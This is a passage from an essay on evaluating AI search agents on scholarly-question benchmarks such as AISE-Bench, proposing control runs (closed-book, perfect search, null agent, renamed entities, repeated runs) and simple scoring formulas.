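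Zhang and colleagues write that their framework can easily be extended to OpenAlex. OpenAlex differs from AMiner in how it splits and merges authors, how it ranks search results and which fields it has, so an agent whose prompts were tuned on AMiner might lose much of its advantage there. It would be useful to run the same agents on the same questions in both databases, with a separate answer key for each, to see how much the agents' ranking changes.

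Real users bring a different mix of questions. The AISE-Bench questions came from real users, but the researchers chose the 150 test questions to cover a range of disciplines, types of entity and levels of difficulty. The average may therefore give rare kinds of question more weight than they have in AMiner's traffic. This could matter, since every method did better on questions that only require retrieving facts than on those that require comparing or summarising them, and ReAct and CodeAct fell by nearly 10 points between the two. A service could estimate its own result by weighting the score for each type of question by how often its users ask it:

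`expected score = Σ w_k · s_k`

Here w_k is the share of users' questions that are of type k, and s_k is the agent's score on that type. The estimate still leaves out questions that the nine calls can't answer, because the benchmark excludes them.

AISE-Bench's published results also cover models that newer ones have since replaced. The recent results with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra come from other tests, and the scaffold that worked best with Gemini 3 Pro may not work best with them. When Wiedmann and colleagues repeated their experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit rose from the third most important setting to the most important.

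### Five control runs

A few more runs can test most of these explanations, and a scholarly benchmark with 150 questions is small enough to make those runs practical.

| Control | What the tester does | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | Removes the calls and asks for the model's best guess | Memory |
| Perfect search | Gives the agent the gold records at the start | Failures in reading and reasoning |
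| An agent that does nothing | Submits an empty answer, then the most common gold answer, to every question | Marks that require no skill |
| Renamed entities | Changes names and facts throughout a private copy | Whether answers come from the database |
| Repeated runs | Runs the same agent at least five times | Variation between runs |

Prompt instructions can change a score. AssistantBench's prompt tells agents not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that this lowered some models' accuracy because they gave no answer even when they had found the right information. In a closed-book run, the same instruction would make the score understate what a model can recall.

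*ScholarCatalyst* (2026), which tests whether agents can find papers that inspired later research, has one of the more thorough sets of controls. In its closed-book run, the model lists up to 30 papers from memory, and a search engine matches each title to the closest result. This probably overstates memory, because an invented title can still match a real and correct paper. The model is also given the title and abstract of the later paper, which the agent normally isn't. Another control gives the agent the later paper's bibliography, which averages 54 entries, 46 of them in the searchable collection. This is close to perfect search, but the agent still has to identify which cited papers inspired the later one.

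An evaluation that requires an agent to use its tools still needs a closed-book run. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) compares Claude Sonnet 5 with no tools, with web search, with the Redpine search product, and with both. In each condition with tools, the model must begin with a tool call so that it can't answer from memory alone. But a model can still ignore the result and give the answer it already had. Evaluators could detect this by changing the facts in the database and checking whether the answers change, but not by counting calls.

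Testers can combine the controls in one figure. Wiedmann and colleagues calculate how much of the gap between a model alone and a specialised system their agent closes. For a scholarly benchmark, let C be the closed-book score, A the agent's score and P the score with perfect search. The share of the possible gain that the agent achieves is

`G = (A − C) / (P − C)`

Suppose two agents both score 0.61 and would both score 0.85 with perfect search. If the first agent's model scores 0.20 from memory, the agent achieves 63% of the possible gain from search. If the second agent's model scores 0.50 from memory, the agent achieves 31%. The second agent is just as useful to somebody who wants right answers to these questions, but it would probably do worse on a database of unfamiliar people and papers. When the score from memory is close to the score with perfect search, as it may soon be for questions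 about well-known scholars, a small chance difference in any of the three scores can greatly change the percentage. The benchmark then needs harder or less familiar questions.
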